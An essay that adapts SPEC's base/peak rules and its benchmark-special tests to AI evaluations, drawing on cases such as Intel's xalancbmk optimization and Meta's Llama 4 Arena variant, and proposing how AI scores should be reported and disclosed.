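SPEC's (1994) rules for CPU95 also limited base results to four optimization options. SPEC admitted that four was "a known arbitrary cut-off", chosen to discourage long and arcane lists. The limit was hard to enforce because vendors could pack several options into one. SPEC took eight paragraphs to explain how to count options, for example that "-K inline,unroll,strip_mine" counts as three. The rules for the next suites, CPU2000, have fourteen paragraphs on counting, including one on hidden switches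 (SPEC, 2006).

The 2026 rules don't limit the number of options. A limit would work even worse for AI models, because one effort setting can make a model reason eight times as long.

### The rules for SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC divides the 52 benchmarks of CPU 2026 into four suites. For a base result, the tester has to compile all programs of a given language in a suite with the same compiler and the same flags, in the same order. Flags can differ between languages and between suites. The tester also has to run the same number of copies, or request the same number of threads, for each program and keep the run-time environment the same.

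Base results exclude two kinds of optimization that peak results can use:

- *Feedback-directed optimization* means compiling a program, running it on sample data, and compiling it again using what the first run showed. SPEC allowed this in base results for CPU95 and CPU2000 but now allows it only in peak results. The tester has to use SPEC's training data for it, which is separate from the data for the timed run.
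- *Assertion flags* tell the compiler something about a program that it did not work out from the source code, such as that two pointers never refer to the same memory. If this is untrue of another program, that program may crash or give wrong answers. SPEC therefore considers these flags unsafe for general use without careful checks.

The main exception to the common-flags rule is for *portability flags*, which let a program build and run correctly on a particular system. A SPEC committee has to approve each one, and normally does so only if the program will not work without it. If the same problem occurs in several places in a suite, the tester has to solve it the same way each time. SPEC also allows narrower exceptions. Threading flags can differ between programs that use different threading methods, and a tester can drop some flags for programs written in more than one language if the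 compilers are incompatible.

For a peak result, the tester can choose different flags, copies, threads and environment settings for each program. Neither base nor peak results may use benchmark specials, which are optimizations too narrow to help real work. Any valid base result also satisfies the peak rules, so a tester can reuse it as the peak result for a program that doesn't benefit from tuning.

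Peak results are optional, and on SPEC's website they always appear with their base results. Elsewhere, a company can advertise a peak result alone but must supply the base result on request. Any SPEC member can also ask for the raw result file. The company must provide it within ten working days, and the file then becomes public. In SPEC's example, a company claims a peak score of 1,000. The file shows that its machine used 50 chips, and a competitor can then point out that its own machine scored 999 with 25.

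The rules let a company publish an estimated peak score without a base score, as long as it marks the number as an estimate. An AI version of the rules should not copy this exemption, because a developer could avoid reporting base scores at launch by calling all its launch scores preliminary.

In 1995, SPEC called its tuned integer result SPECint95 and its base result SPECint_base95, which made the tuned result look like the standard score. The names now, in 2026, end in either "_base" or "_peak". AI reports should also label both scores, so that neither looks like the standard one.

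### Reading one published result

In July 2026, SPEC published a CPU 2017 result for a server, the xFusion FusionServer 2288 V8. CPU 2017, the predecessor of the 2026 suites, has the same distinction between base and peak.

The heading lists xFusion as both the test sponsor and the tester, so the vendor measured its own product. It also gives the test date as June 2026 and says customers could get the hardware from May 2025 and the software from April 2026.

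The first row of results is for a Perl interpreter, with 32 copies, a time of 322 seconds and a rate of 158. The rate is the number of copies multiplied by the reference machine's time and divided by the tested machine's time. SPEC gives the reference time as 1,592 seconds, so the calculation is

32 × 1,592 / 322 = 158.

Two more runs of the same program are listed below this, at 322 and 321 seconds. An asterisk marks the median run, the one that counts toward the score. The other nine programs follow in the same format, also with 32 copies. Their rates range from 89.0 for a data compression program to 459 for a video compression program. The geometric mean of all ten rates is 207, the headline base score. The peak score is listed as "Not Run".

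The hardware and software sections list the processor, memory, operating system and compilers. They also show that xFusion set the firmware to favour performance, which raises power use.

The base flags are listed further down, with one list for the five C programs and another for the four C++ programs. At least eight entries in the C list affect optimization, twice the number SPEC allowed in 1995. They include options for this family of processors and a special memory library. A base result is therefore still heavily tuned, but the tuning is the same for every program in the same language.

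The suite has only one Fortran program, which generates Sudoku puzzles, so the "common" Fortran flags apply only to that program. A tester can choose them to suit it, within the limits for base results. Likewise, if an AI suite allowed separate settings for mathematics, programming and medicine but had only one benchmark for each, its base scores would effectively be peak scores.

The portability flags are listed separately. All ten programs use a flag for 64-bit data, and two also use one that identifies the system as Linux.

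### A proposal for AI scores

SPEC's approach is established practice, but the AI version described below is a proposal. AI testers already follow parts of it. ARC Prize publishes labelled scores from two set-ups, Artificial Analysis lists the same model at several effort levels, and OpenAI ran its models at xhigh effort for its GPT-5.5 results. But none of these practices requires a developer to publish a common-settings score beside a tuned one.

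Under the proposal, an AI base score uses one declared effort setting, one scaffold and one sampling rule for a whole suite of benchmarks. A peak score can use different choices for each benchmark, but it can appear only with its base score. The table shows the AI equivalents of the main SPEC rules.

| SPEC rule for base results | AI base score | AI peak score |
|---|---|---|
| Same flags in the same order for each language in a suite | One effort setting and scaffold for the whole suite | Any effort setting and scaffold for each benchmark |
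| Same number of copies of every program | Same temperature, number of attempts and method of choosing an answer | For example, a vote on one benchmark and a single answer on another |
| No feedback-directed optimization | No prompts adjusted to a particular benchmark | Prompts adjusted on practice tasks that don't count towards the score |
| No assertion flags | No hints beyond the benchmark's own text | Hints, if the report discloses them |
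| Approved portability flags | Approved changes that a model needs to take the test | The same changes |

Suppose every answer in a mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, but the questions don't include this fact. A tester who gives the model this hint is doing much the same thing as a programmer who uses an assertion flag. The hint is true for the competition but would be false for most questions users ask.

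The AI rule should be stricter than SPEC's for scores published outside an official website. SPEC can let companies advertise a peak score alone because its members can demand the base score, and the companies' competitors have a reason to do so. AI developers have no obligation to give one another base scores on request, so the base score has to be in the same table, chart or sentence as the peak score.

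SPEC requires each vendor to use the same settings across programs, but lets vendors choose their own compilers and flags. Under an equivalent rule for AI evaluations, OpenAI could run a whole suite in the set-up that preserves GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning and call the result a base score. ARC Prize instead uses a common scaffold for every company's models. A report should state whether its settings are the same across benchmarks, across models or both. An independent tester who runs all the models can usually keep the scaffold and the sampling rule the same across both.

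### An example with two models

In a hypothetical example, an independent tester compares two models, Alder and Birch, on four benchmarks with 100 tasks each. For the base scores, the tester uses one scaffold, each model's default effort setting and a single answer per run, and averages five runs. For the peak scores, the tester uses separate practice tasks to look for the best settings for each model and benchmark. The figures in brackets are costs per task.

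| Benchmark | Alder base | Birch base | Alder peak | Birch peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% ($0.10) | 62% ($0.08) | 76% ($0.30) | 84% ($1.60) |
| Software repair | 58% ($0.60) | 50% ($0.50) | 62% ($1.30) | 66% ($4.00) |
| Science questions | 66% ($0.05) | 64% ($0.06) | 68% ($0.15) | 67% ($0.40) |
| Customer service | 74% ($0.25) | 68% ($0.20) | 74% ($0.25) | 71% ($0.80) |
| Average | 67% ($0.25) | 61% ($0.21) | 70% ($0.50) | 72% ($1.70) |

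Alder leads by 6 points on the base scores, and Birch leads by 2 points on the peak scores. In mathematics, the tester used a vote among three answers for Alder and among 20 for Birch, which raised Birch's cost to 20 times its base cost. The tester found no better setting for Alder on customer service and reused the base score.

A company that wants to use a model without much preparation should prefer Alder. A company that will tune its system might prefer Birch, but would pay 3.4 times as much per task as for a tuned Alder. A 2-point lead on 400 tasks could also easily be due to chance, while the cost difference is too large for that.

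Half of Birch's improvement comes from mathematics, which the averages don't show. A buyer with no mathematical work would gain much less from tuning, so the table has to include the score for each benchmark. In a January 1996 post, *why does Spec95 cost anything?*, Mashey writes that SPEC always insisted on publishing all of the numbers, because readers need to know which programs resemble their own work.

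Without a rule, Birch's developer could take two scores from the table and advertise Birch's peak score of 72% against Alder's base score of 67%. xAI's Grok 3 chart made the same kind of comparison.

Adding base scores to a report that already has peak scores is relatively cheap for AI models. Five runs of the suite cost $3,400 for Birch at its peak settings and $420 at its base settings, so the base scores add about 12% to the cost. For SPEC's testers in 1995, adding a second result roughly doubled the machine time.

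### Choosing the base setting

SPEC's rule would allow a developer to declare maximum effort for the whole suite and call the result a base score. This matters more for AI than for processors because slow, aggressive optimization takes extra time only when a program is compiled, while running a model at maximum effort uses extra compute for every answer. The AI rule therefore has to specify how much compute a base score can use.

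Any choice of settings will look arbitrary to someone. SPEC concedes this about its own two points, which it picked from a range that runs from no optimization to rewriting the source code. Its 1995 announcement compared benchmarks with the official fuel economy figures for cars, which are a useful reference although probably no driver gets exactly the listed mileage. The base setting needs to be close to ordinary use and hard to manipulate. The three main candidates are the product's default, a fixed token cap and a fixed price.

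**The product's default** is the setting customers get if they change nothing. Using it requires no agreement between companies, and each developer can choose a default that suits its model. But a developer can also raise the default to improve its base score. If Birch's default went from medium to high effort just before launch, its base score might rise from 61% to 66% and its cost from $0.21 to $0.50 per task. The developer could then lower the default a month later.

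Default settings also change for ordinary reasons, as they did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so comparing default scores between generations partly measures the change in defaults. This is the right comparison for a customer who never changes the settings, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know how much better the new model is.

Some of SPEC's rules on unreleased products would help here. SPEC requires all components of a tested system to be generally available within three months of publication. A tester who learns that the final version of an unreleased system will be more than 1.75% slower overall must publish a new result. Similarly, an AI developer that lowers its default within three months of publishing a base score should have to rerun the test or withdraw the score. The base score should also use the default that ordinary customers of the named product get, because a developer's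 app and API may have different defaults.

**A fixed token cap** gives every model the same nominal limit and can stay the same for years. AISI has kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose. Developers can still change how much work fits under the cap. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average three, a cap of 30,000 tokens allows the first to write 120,000 characters and the second 90,000. A developer could also use a larger model that needs fewer tokens, or move work to a helper model or search service whose tokens don't count, so the rule would have to cover every model that contributes to the answer. A cap that is generous today may also cut off the next generation of models before they finish.

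**A fixed price** per task, such as $0.25, accounts for model size and is easy for buyers to understand. But developers set their own prices. A developer that halves its prices for the launch month doubles the tokens its model can use, so the score may rise although the model is the same. An AI rule would need something like TPC's ban on special pricing. Even honest price cuts would make old scores hard to compare with new ones. Models with downloadable weights have no single price, since several companies may offer them at different rates.

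The default is the best choice for reports about a product, provided that the tokens used and the cost appear next to the score. Cheating by raising the default is expensive, because all the customers who rely on it pay more and wait longer, or the developer pays for the extra compute itself if it charges a flat subscription. The higher cost would also appear in the table. A fixed token cap is better for following progress over several years. It is better to report the price than to use it as a limit, because readers can then see what each score cost even if prices later change.

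### Exceptions for models with different interfaces

Models differ in how they receive tools, images and instructions, so a tester can't always send the same request to each. SPEC's portability rules offer a criterion for deciding which differences to allow. In 1992, SPEC allowed a change only if the program would otherwise fail to compile, fail to run or produce the wrong result. The CPU2000 rules give the example of a program that breaks a language standard and fails at a high optimization level. The tester may add a flag that turns off only the assumption causing the failure.

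For an AI base score, an exception should have to meet similar conditions:

- Without the change, the model can't take the test, or the scoring program can't read its answers.
- The change does as little as possible beyond fixing this.
- The tester uses the same solution wherever the same problem occurs in the suite.
- The benchmark's owner approves the change, and the report lists it.

Converting a tool description from one provider's format to another's would qualify, as would omitting a temperature setting that a provider's interface rejects or shrinking an image that exceeds a model's size limit. A lower limit on output length could also qualify if a model can't produce more, since SPEC accepts some flags that set resource limits. A prompt explaining how to approach the tasks would not qualify, because the model can take the test without it.

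A change of format may still affect the score. SPEC asks for alternative source code to be performance-neutral, and AI testers can check a format change for neutrality by running the same tasks in both formats on a model that accepts either. They then see whether the scores differ by more than chance. This would reveal an obvious advantage, but it does not prove that the change is neutral for the model that needs it.

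Features that preserve a model's earlier reasoning are a harder case. GPT-6 Astra used them for its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The model could play the games without them, so they do not meet the first condition. OpenAI could reply that discarding a model's reasoning between steps is an unusual way to use it. If the benchmark's owner agrees, it would be better to change the base rule so that every model can use its provider's documented method of keeping its reasoning. An exception for one model would deny the others a feature that might also have raised their scores.

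### Objections

The most practical objection is that buyers want one number. Church and Alonso, drawing on Mashey's talk, report that even two were too many for the market. They don't specify which two SPEC "originally" proposed, but that word suggests a time before base and peak existed, so their account isn't direct evidence about those two scores. It does fit what happened in 1994, when vendors could choose which result to advertise and advertised only the higher one.

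Under the proposed rule, a developer may publish the base score alone, as xFusion did for its server, but not the peak score alone. A newspaper or buyer that wants a single number from the report can therefore always use the base score. A leaderboard can rank models by base score and show the peak score and the costs in other columns.

A single number can also look more precise than it is. In another post from the same month, Mashey called it silly to argue over SPEC scores to three significant digits and recommended thinking of them as ranges. AI base scores have the same problem, so they should be reported with an error range.

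Another objection is that a common setting may penalise a model that works differently from the others. For example, a developer may have designed its model to reason briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones, or trained it to work in a particular scaffold.

Models that adjust their own reasoning are easier to handle. SPEC allows base results to use at least some techniques that monitor a program as it runs and adapt the computer to it, because these may need no special settings or action by the user. An AI base score should likewise fix the settings the tester chooses and let the model vary how much it reasons within them. A system that sends easy questions to a smaller model would also be acceptable if ordinary customers get the same system. The report has to count all the compute involved, just as SPEC's example counts a machine that reserves 4 of its 64 cores for the optimizer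 as a 64-core machine.

The objection is stronger for a model that depends on its own scaffold. Such a model may do worse in a common scaffold than it does for most of its customers, and a footnote won't fully correct the impression the table gives. The developer can run the whole suite in its own scaffold and publish the result as a separate, labelled base score. If the scaffold helps on only some of the benchmarks, the developer can use it for those in the peak score. Readers then have to decide which set-up is closer to what they would use. Mashey's posts make a similar point about compilers. Many people use a simple set of optimizations, while others analyse and tune their code at length, and the share of customers who tune varies by vendor and market.

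The last objection, that two points contain less information than a capability curve, is true. For processors, Mashey suggested running programs over a range of sizes and basing the score on the area under the resulting performance curve. His reason was that a benchmark of a fixed size may fit into one computer's fast memory and so hide the advantage of a computer with more fast memory.

A curve can't replace the base and peak scores, however, because it usually varies only the budget. Birch's peak score in mathematics came from a vote among 20 answers, which would not appear on a curve made by giving single attempts more tokens. A curve also needs a scaffold, a sampling rule and an effort setting, and without the base rule a tester could choose these separately for each benchmark. With four benchmarks and ten models, a report would have 40 curves, and few readers would compare them all.

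If the tester can afford it, it is best to draw the curve with the base scaffold and sampling rule, mark the base score on it, and show the peak score as a separate point at its own cost. For agents that submit answers as they work, one long run per attempt provides most of the data for the curve. If the budget covers only the curve or the peak score, the curve is usually more useful because it shows what a customer can gain by spending more, without tuning anything.

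## Telling general improvements from tuning to the test

SPEC bans benchmark specials even in peak results, and enforcing the ban means telling a special from a real improvement that also raises the score. In January 1996, Mashey ranked ways of tuning for a benchmark from sensible to dishonest. At the sensible end, engineers use a benchmark to find and fix weaknesses in their compiler, which helps other programs too. Further along, they add optimizations that help little besides the benchmark. Near the dishonest end, he put a Fortran compiler that searched a program's text for "DONGARRA", the surname of an author of the Linpack benchmark. If it found the name, it treated the program as Linpack and produced perfect code for it. He considered it worse still for an optimization to generate wrong code that the benchmark happened not to expose.

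### matrix300 and the memory cache

SPEC's 1989 suite had ten programs, and one of them, matrix300, did nothing but multiply matrices. It spent 99% of its time on a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement. SPEC chose it to exercise the computer's memory. A processor keeps recently used numbers in a cache, a small, fast memory. When it multiplies large matrices in the obvious order, new numbers push the old ones out of the cache before it needs them again, so it keeps waiting for the slower main memory.

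A technique called blocking avoids most of this waiting. The compiler rearranges the loops so that the processor works through the matrices in blocks small enough to fit in the cache, finishing with each block before moving on. On an IBM Powerstation 550, matrix300 ran more than nine times as fast when compiled this way as it did with the standard compiler, and its score rose to 729.8. The other programs' scores ranged from just over 30 to just over 140, and eight of the ten programs' scores hardly changed with the new compiler.

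The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten programs' scores, so a ninefold gain on the matrix arithmetic program alone raised it by about 25% (the tenth root of 9 is about 1.25). A customer whose software did no matrix arithmetic would have seen the higher score but no gain in speed.

In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992), Case calls blocking an important advance that helps in many environments, and says the problem was the weight matrix300 carried in the overall score. SPEC dropped matrix300 that year and moved the input data for all its programs into separate files. The data for matrix300 had been part of the program text, so an aggressive compiler could have done most of the computation before the timed run began.

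Mashey contrasted matrix300 with eqntott, a program in SPEC's 1992 suite. Speeding up a few lines of it raised vendors' overall integer scores by about 20%. Another engineer, Cliff Click, replied that the technique, handling several small numbers at once, was just right for jobs such as filtering large images. Mashey had no objection to a compiler that applied it generally, but everything he had seen suggested that vendors' compilers were built to detect eqntott's code specifically. Click agreed that they usually applied the technique only to code that matched very closely. The same technique can therefore be a general improvement or tuning to the test, depending on how narrowly the vendor applies it.

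### Oracle's discrete transactions

TPC's early benchmarks, TPC-A and TPC-B, simulated simple bank transactions. Oracle announced version 7 of its database in June 1992 with much higher scores on both, partly because of a new option called discrete transactions.

When an ordinary Oracle transaction changed a record, the database saved the old version so that a long query already running could still read the figures as they stood at its start. A discrete transaction held back its changes until the end and saved no old version, which made it faster, but a long query that needed the old version would fail. A discrete transaction also could not read its own changes or alter the same block of data twice. TPC-A's transaction had to read an account's balance after updating it, so the testers needed a workaround.

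Levine (1992), in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"*, set out these limits. He worked for Tandem, a competitor, but quoted Oracle's manual for many of them. He reported that the TPC-B score of one computer, a VAX 6000-560, rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second between versions 6 and 7. Oracle's option was not the only cause of this increase, because the testers had also changed how the database looked up accounts, and Levine thought that other internal improvements probably contributed. A run of version 7 with the option switched off would have separated the option's effect from the others.

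In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the option solely to inflate its TPC-A results. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Standish called the option poorly documented and said very few users, if any, could build real applications with it. Oracle replied that it had followed the specifications, which did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley (1998), who was the TPC's chief executive during the dispute, grants in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that this defence had some justification.

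Berenson (1993), an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), gave a more searching defence in a newsgroup post, *Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*. He wrote that several parties had studied the results for violations and that TPC had rejected the only challenge. He thought specials were "in the eye of the beholder". DEC's own database, Rdb, had features that helped only with heavy updating, and nobody called those specials. He suspected that people objected to discrete transactions mainly because they were so unlike the rest of Oracle's product. He also asked how a vendor could prove its innocence, and whether one customer using the feature would be enough, or two, or ten.

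Berenson had interests on both sides, since DEC sold a rival database but also published results with Oracle7. His question about proof is good, but his comparison with Rdb is weaker. A feature for heavy updating can serve many customers, whereas discrete transactions disabled the ability to run long queries alongside updates, which Oracle's customers relied on.

TPC never ruled on whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special. Instead, in September 1993 it added Clause 0.2 to its rules, which bans implementations that improve benchmark results without improving real-world performance or pricing. The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October.

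The version of Clause 0.2 in the TPC standard of 2010 answers part of Berenson's objection. It does not ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt, only for a "clear preponderance" of evidence, judged from eight groups of questions:

- Is the implementation generally available, documented and supported?
- Do restrictions limit its use outside TPC benchmarks?
- Is it poorly integrated into the larger product?
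- Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark in a way that would not work more generally?
- Does the vendor discourage its use, or fail to promote it?
- Does it require uncommon sophistication from the user?
- Is its pricing unusual?
- Are customers in the relevant market using it, and if so, how many?

Oracle sold and documented discrete transactions, so they do well on the first question. They do badly on the restrictions, on how closely they fit the benchmark, and on the skill required, since users had to know how the database physically arranged its records. Knowing how many customers used them might have settled the matter, but TPC never held the inquiry that would have established the number.

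### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

SPEC CPU 2017 includes xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats such as web pages. In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a note to many published results. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler improved xalancbmk by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with narrow applicability. SPEC would no longer publish results that used the optimization, but it left the old ones in its database.

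Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results were annotated, and cites an estimate that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. If xalancbmk was the only one of the ten programs in that score to benefit, it must have run about 2.4 times as fast, because the score is a geometric mean and the tenth root of 2.4 is about 1.09.

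SPEC's note does not explain what the compiler did to the program, but ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the effect. It compares a server using the older compiler with one that had a newer, faster Intel processor of nearly the same design and a compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but markedly slower on xalancbmk, the one SPEC had singled out. Comparing two different servers is not a controlled test, but the server with the faster processor should not have been slower on that program alone.

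Full disclosure alone did not reveal the benchmark-specific optimization. An annotated result for a Tyrone Systems server, first published in September 2022, lists the same compiler flags for xalancbmk as for the other three C++ programs, as the rules for base results require. The optimization was inside the compiler, so a reader could not have found it from the settings.

### SPEC's tests for a benchmark special

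The SPEC CPU 2026 rules define a "special" as a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independent, real-world code. SPEC provides four tests, labelled A to D, for deciding whether a method qualifies.

Under *Test A*, a method is a special if it recognises the benchmark, for example by its name or file path, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that someone could only have got from the benchmark before compiling it.

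A method counts as a general improvement under *Test B* if the vendor shows that it speeds up at least one piece of independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75%. The speedup is measured by comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off.

If a method meets only one of these tests, that test determines the classification. If it meets both or neither, SPEC weighs the indicators in tests C and D. Test C lists signs that a method is a special, such as conditions so specific that a real program would hardly ever satisfy them, and test D lists signs that it is not, such as a benefit to very different kinds of code or acceptance into a compiler maintained by an open community. Failing test B does not by itself make a method a special, and SPEC's committee can review unusual cases.

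Blocking would pass test B easily. SPEC described Intel's optimization as using prior knowledge of the code and data, which matches test A. Discrete transactions might well pass test B too, since a single bank with short, simple updates could show a gain above 1.75%. TPC's clause instead requires technology that a significant number of users would plausibly adopt, so SPEC and TPC could rule differently on the same feature.

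Meeting the 1.75% threshold shows that a method has some benefit elsewhere, but not that the benefit is close in size to the gain on the benchmark. A method that makes one benchmark nine times as fast and an independent program 2% faster would pass.

SPEC explicitly permits "flag mining", which means running experiments to find the best compiler flags for a benchmark. This is reasonable for processors because the flags are already available to everyone, customers can run the same search on their own programs, and the speedup will persist on later runs.

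### Adapting the tests to AI

The table gives a proposed AI version of each test.

| Test | Version for AI evaluations |
|---|---|
| A: a special | The system recognises the benchmark, contains its tasks or answers, or uses facts that someone learned from its test tasks |
| B: not a special | The method raises scores on independently written tasks of a kind customers have, by more than chance explains |
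| C: signs of a special | The method relies on wording, formats or tools that would make no sense in a customer's work |
| D: signs against | The method helps on very different benchmarks or with other models, and the developer recommends it to customers |

Test B needs tasks that nobody used in developing the method. The tester should run them with and without the method at the same token budget. If the budgets differ, the gain may come from extra compute, as it could in the self-criticism methods that Mirzaei compared with voting.

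SPEC's threshold does not suit AI evaluations, because AI scores vary more from run to run. The model in the earlier example has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance on each of another 50. With ten runs in each condition, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a measured gain of 1.75 points could easily be due to chance. The tester would need about 235 such tasks to bring the standard error down to half that gain, and more to allow for the choice of tasks. A better rule is to require that the gain's error range exclude zero, and to report the gain on the independent tasks next to the gain on the benchmark. If a method adds 12 points on the benchmark and 2 on the independent tasks, readers can then see that most of the improvement does not transfer.

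Test B also needs to include the question from Clause 0.2 about how many customers would use the method. Prompts take almost no effort to write and test, so a developer can usually find some set of tasks on which a given prompt helps.

### Prompts and scaffolds with inside knowledge

A prompt for a software repair benchmark might tell the model to run the project's existing tests before it submits a change. Writing this instruction requires no knowledge of the benchmark, and most programmers would want the model to follow it, so it should pass test B. Another prompt might tell the model that the grader checks only the function named in the bug report and that it can ignore the rest of the program. Someone could learn this only by studying the benchmark, so the prompt meets test A. Following it in real work would do harm, because a repair to one function can break others.

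Both prompts are "written for one benchmark" in the sense that a tester wrote them while preparing for it. They differ in where their content came from and whether it applies beyond that benchmark. An instruction to put the answer in a format the scoring program can read belongs instead with the approved exceptions for a model's interface.

Inside knowledge is harder to spot in a scaffold than in a prompt, since few readers will go through the scaffold's code. Suppose a benchmark draws its tasks from twelve software projects, and the scaffold checks which project it is working on and loads notes on how that project's tests run. This is signature detection, so it meets test A. But the notes would also help with new bugs in the same twelve projects, which have real users, so the scaffold may meet test B as well. The classification then depends on tests C and D. A customer with a thirteenth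 project would get no notes and no benefit, and the score would mislead that customer about what to expect. The scaffold therefore counts as a special for a general software repair score.

The developer could turn it into a general feature by having the agent explore any unfamiliar project and write such notes for itself. The compute used to write them would then count as inference compute. OpenAI's features for preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between steps are general in this sense because they do not depend on the ARC-AGI-3 games and developers can use them for other work.

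### Trying every effort setting on the test

Suppose a tester runs a model at five effort settings on the test itself and reports the highest score. Customers can select the winning setting too, and it uses no information about the benchmark, so it is not an optimization made only for the test. SPEC's rules allow flag mining, which is searching for the compiler flags that give the best score, so by analogy they would allow this search.

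Picking the best of several settings rewards luck, just as picking the best of several runs does. With a standard error of 3 points, the best of five equally good settings would score about 3.5 points above its true level on average. Five effort settings, three scaffolds and four prompts make 60 combinations, and the best of 60 equally good ones would score about 7 points too high on average. SPEC's timings vary much less, so a search for compiler flags mostly finds real differences, which makes the analogy with SPEC weaker than it looks.

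Running the chosen setting again and reporting only the new runs removes this kind of luck, but the setting may still suit these particular questions better than others of the same kind. Choosing the setting on separate practice tasks avoids both problems. If a benchmark has no practice tasks, the tester can split it in half, choose the setting on one half and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. If the halves favour different settings, the average describes the whole procedure of searching for and choosing a setting, and the tester should state this in the report.

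### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed this was the Maverick model they could download, but users soon noticed that the public version lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style.

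In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised to optimise for human preference. In the same statement, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the models' answers, and promised to test the public version. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

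Meta answered that it experimented with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Oracle made much the same defence in 1993. In both cases the rules had a gap, but the score would still have misled readers.

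The variant might even have passed test B, since voters liked its answers and some customers might have too. The entry fails because customers could not get the system that earned the score, a simpler problem that both SPEC and TPC cover. Readers can copy a prompt or an effort setting from a good report, but nobody outside Meta could recreate the variant from its name.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found a company and was openly critical of Meta's AI work, which is a reason for some caution, but his account fits what happened on the leaderboard. If he is right, the published table combined results from different models as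 if they came from one, which developers should not do even when reporting peak scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. Developers with this kind of access could see the scores, publish the best one and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models and had felt disadvantaged, and they disclose this.

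LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias from choosing the best variant vanishes quickly, because new votes keep coming in after the choice. This is true of bias caused by luck. The top score among 27 equally good variants would start about two standard errors too high, and new votes would bring it down. But if the variants really differ, the search finds the one that best suits the leaderboard's voters, and new votes will confirm its lead without showing whether it is also better at customers' work.

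LMArena has since changed its rules. Under the policy it published in May 2025, it lists only models available to the public (LMArena, 2025). Developers may still test several variants before release, but if they test more than ten in parallel, LMArena marks the score as provisional until it has collected 2,000 fresh votes. The site, now called Arena, also requires developers to confirm in writing that the version tested before release is identical to the one they will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

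The written confirmation deals directly with what went wrong in April 2025 but does less about the private search. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a stated number of variants at a time, such as three. Publishing the scores matters more than the limit, because readers who know that a developer tried 27 variants can take that into account when judging the winner.

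### Training has no off switch

SPEC's tests rely on the tester being able to identify a method and switch it off. A tester can do this with prompts, scaffolds and effort settings, but not with training. If a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark, the effect spreads through the model's parameters. No flag records it, and there is no version of the finished model without it unless the developer trained one for comparison.

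Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of leaderboard data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts similar to those on the leaderboard. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Someone who had only the last model would have seen a strong score that none of its settings explained.

Intel's optimization had no flag of its own either, but experts can take a compiler apart and read the code it produces. SPEC's 2026 rules also let SPEC review the source code and inputs of any program used in its tests. Nobody can yet read a model's parameters in the same way to see which tasks shaped them, and developers seldom let outsiders examine their training data.

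Training on similar tasks may also produce real improvement. A model trained on competition mathematics may become better at mathematics, much as compilers tuned to speed up the matrix300 benchmark became better at matrix arithmetic. A higher score can come partly from learning the subject and partly from memorising the test, and a developer may not know how much each contributed if its training data included web pages with copies of the benchmark.

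Outsiders can check for tuning to the test by using new tasks written to the same specification as the old ones. Suppose a model scores 82% on a public benchmark and 70% on the new tasks, while four comparable models fall from 78% to 75% on average. The new tasks seem to be about 3 points harder, which leaves 9 points of the first model's 12-point drop unexplained. If that difference is well outside the error range, the most likely reason is familiarity with the public tasks. The method fails if all five developers trained on the public tasks, because their shared drop would make the new tasks look harder than they are.

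### Disclosing the search

A report can't always show whether a configuration was tuned to the test, but it can include the facts readers need to judge. The most important are how many configurations the tester tried, which data they were tried on, and whether the developer recommends the chosen configuration to customers.

The count should cover every combination of model variant, prompt, scaffold and settings whose score someone saw before making the choice, including abandoned ones. In an automated search, this means every candidate the program scored. Developers who can't reconstruct the hundreds of things they tried while building a model can still count the runs on the benchmark itself, which usually leave records, and give a rough figure for the rest, since even "at least 40" is much more informative than no figure.

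The description of the data should specify whether the tester chose the configuration using the test tasks, practice tasks from the same benchmark or unrelated tasks. The developer should also disclose whether it trained the model on the benchmark's tasks, tasks modelled on them or data from the same source, and how it checked. Outsiders can't verify most of this, but they can hold the developer to a specific statement if contradictory evidence turns up later.

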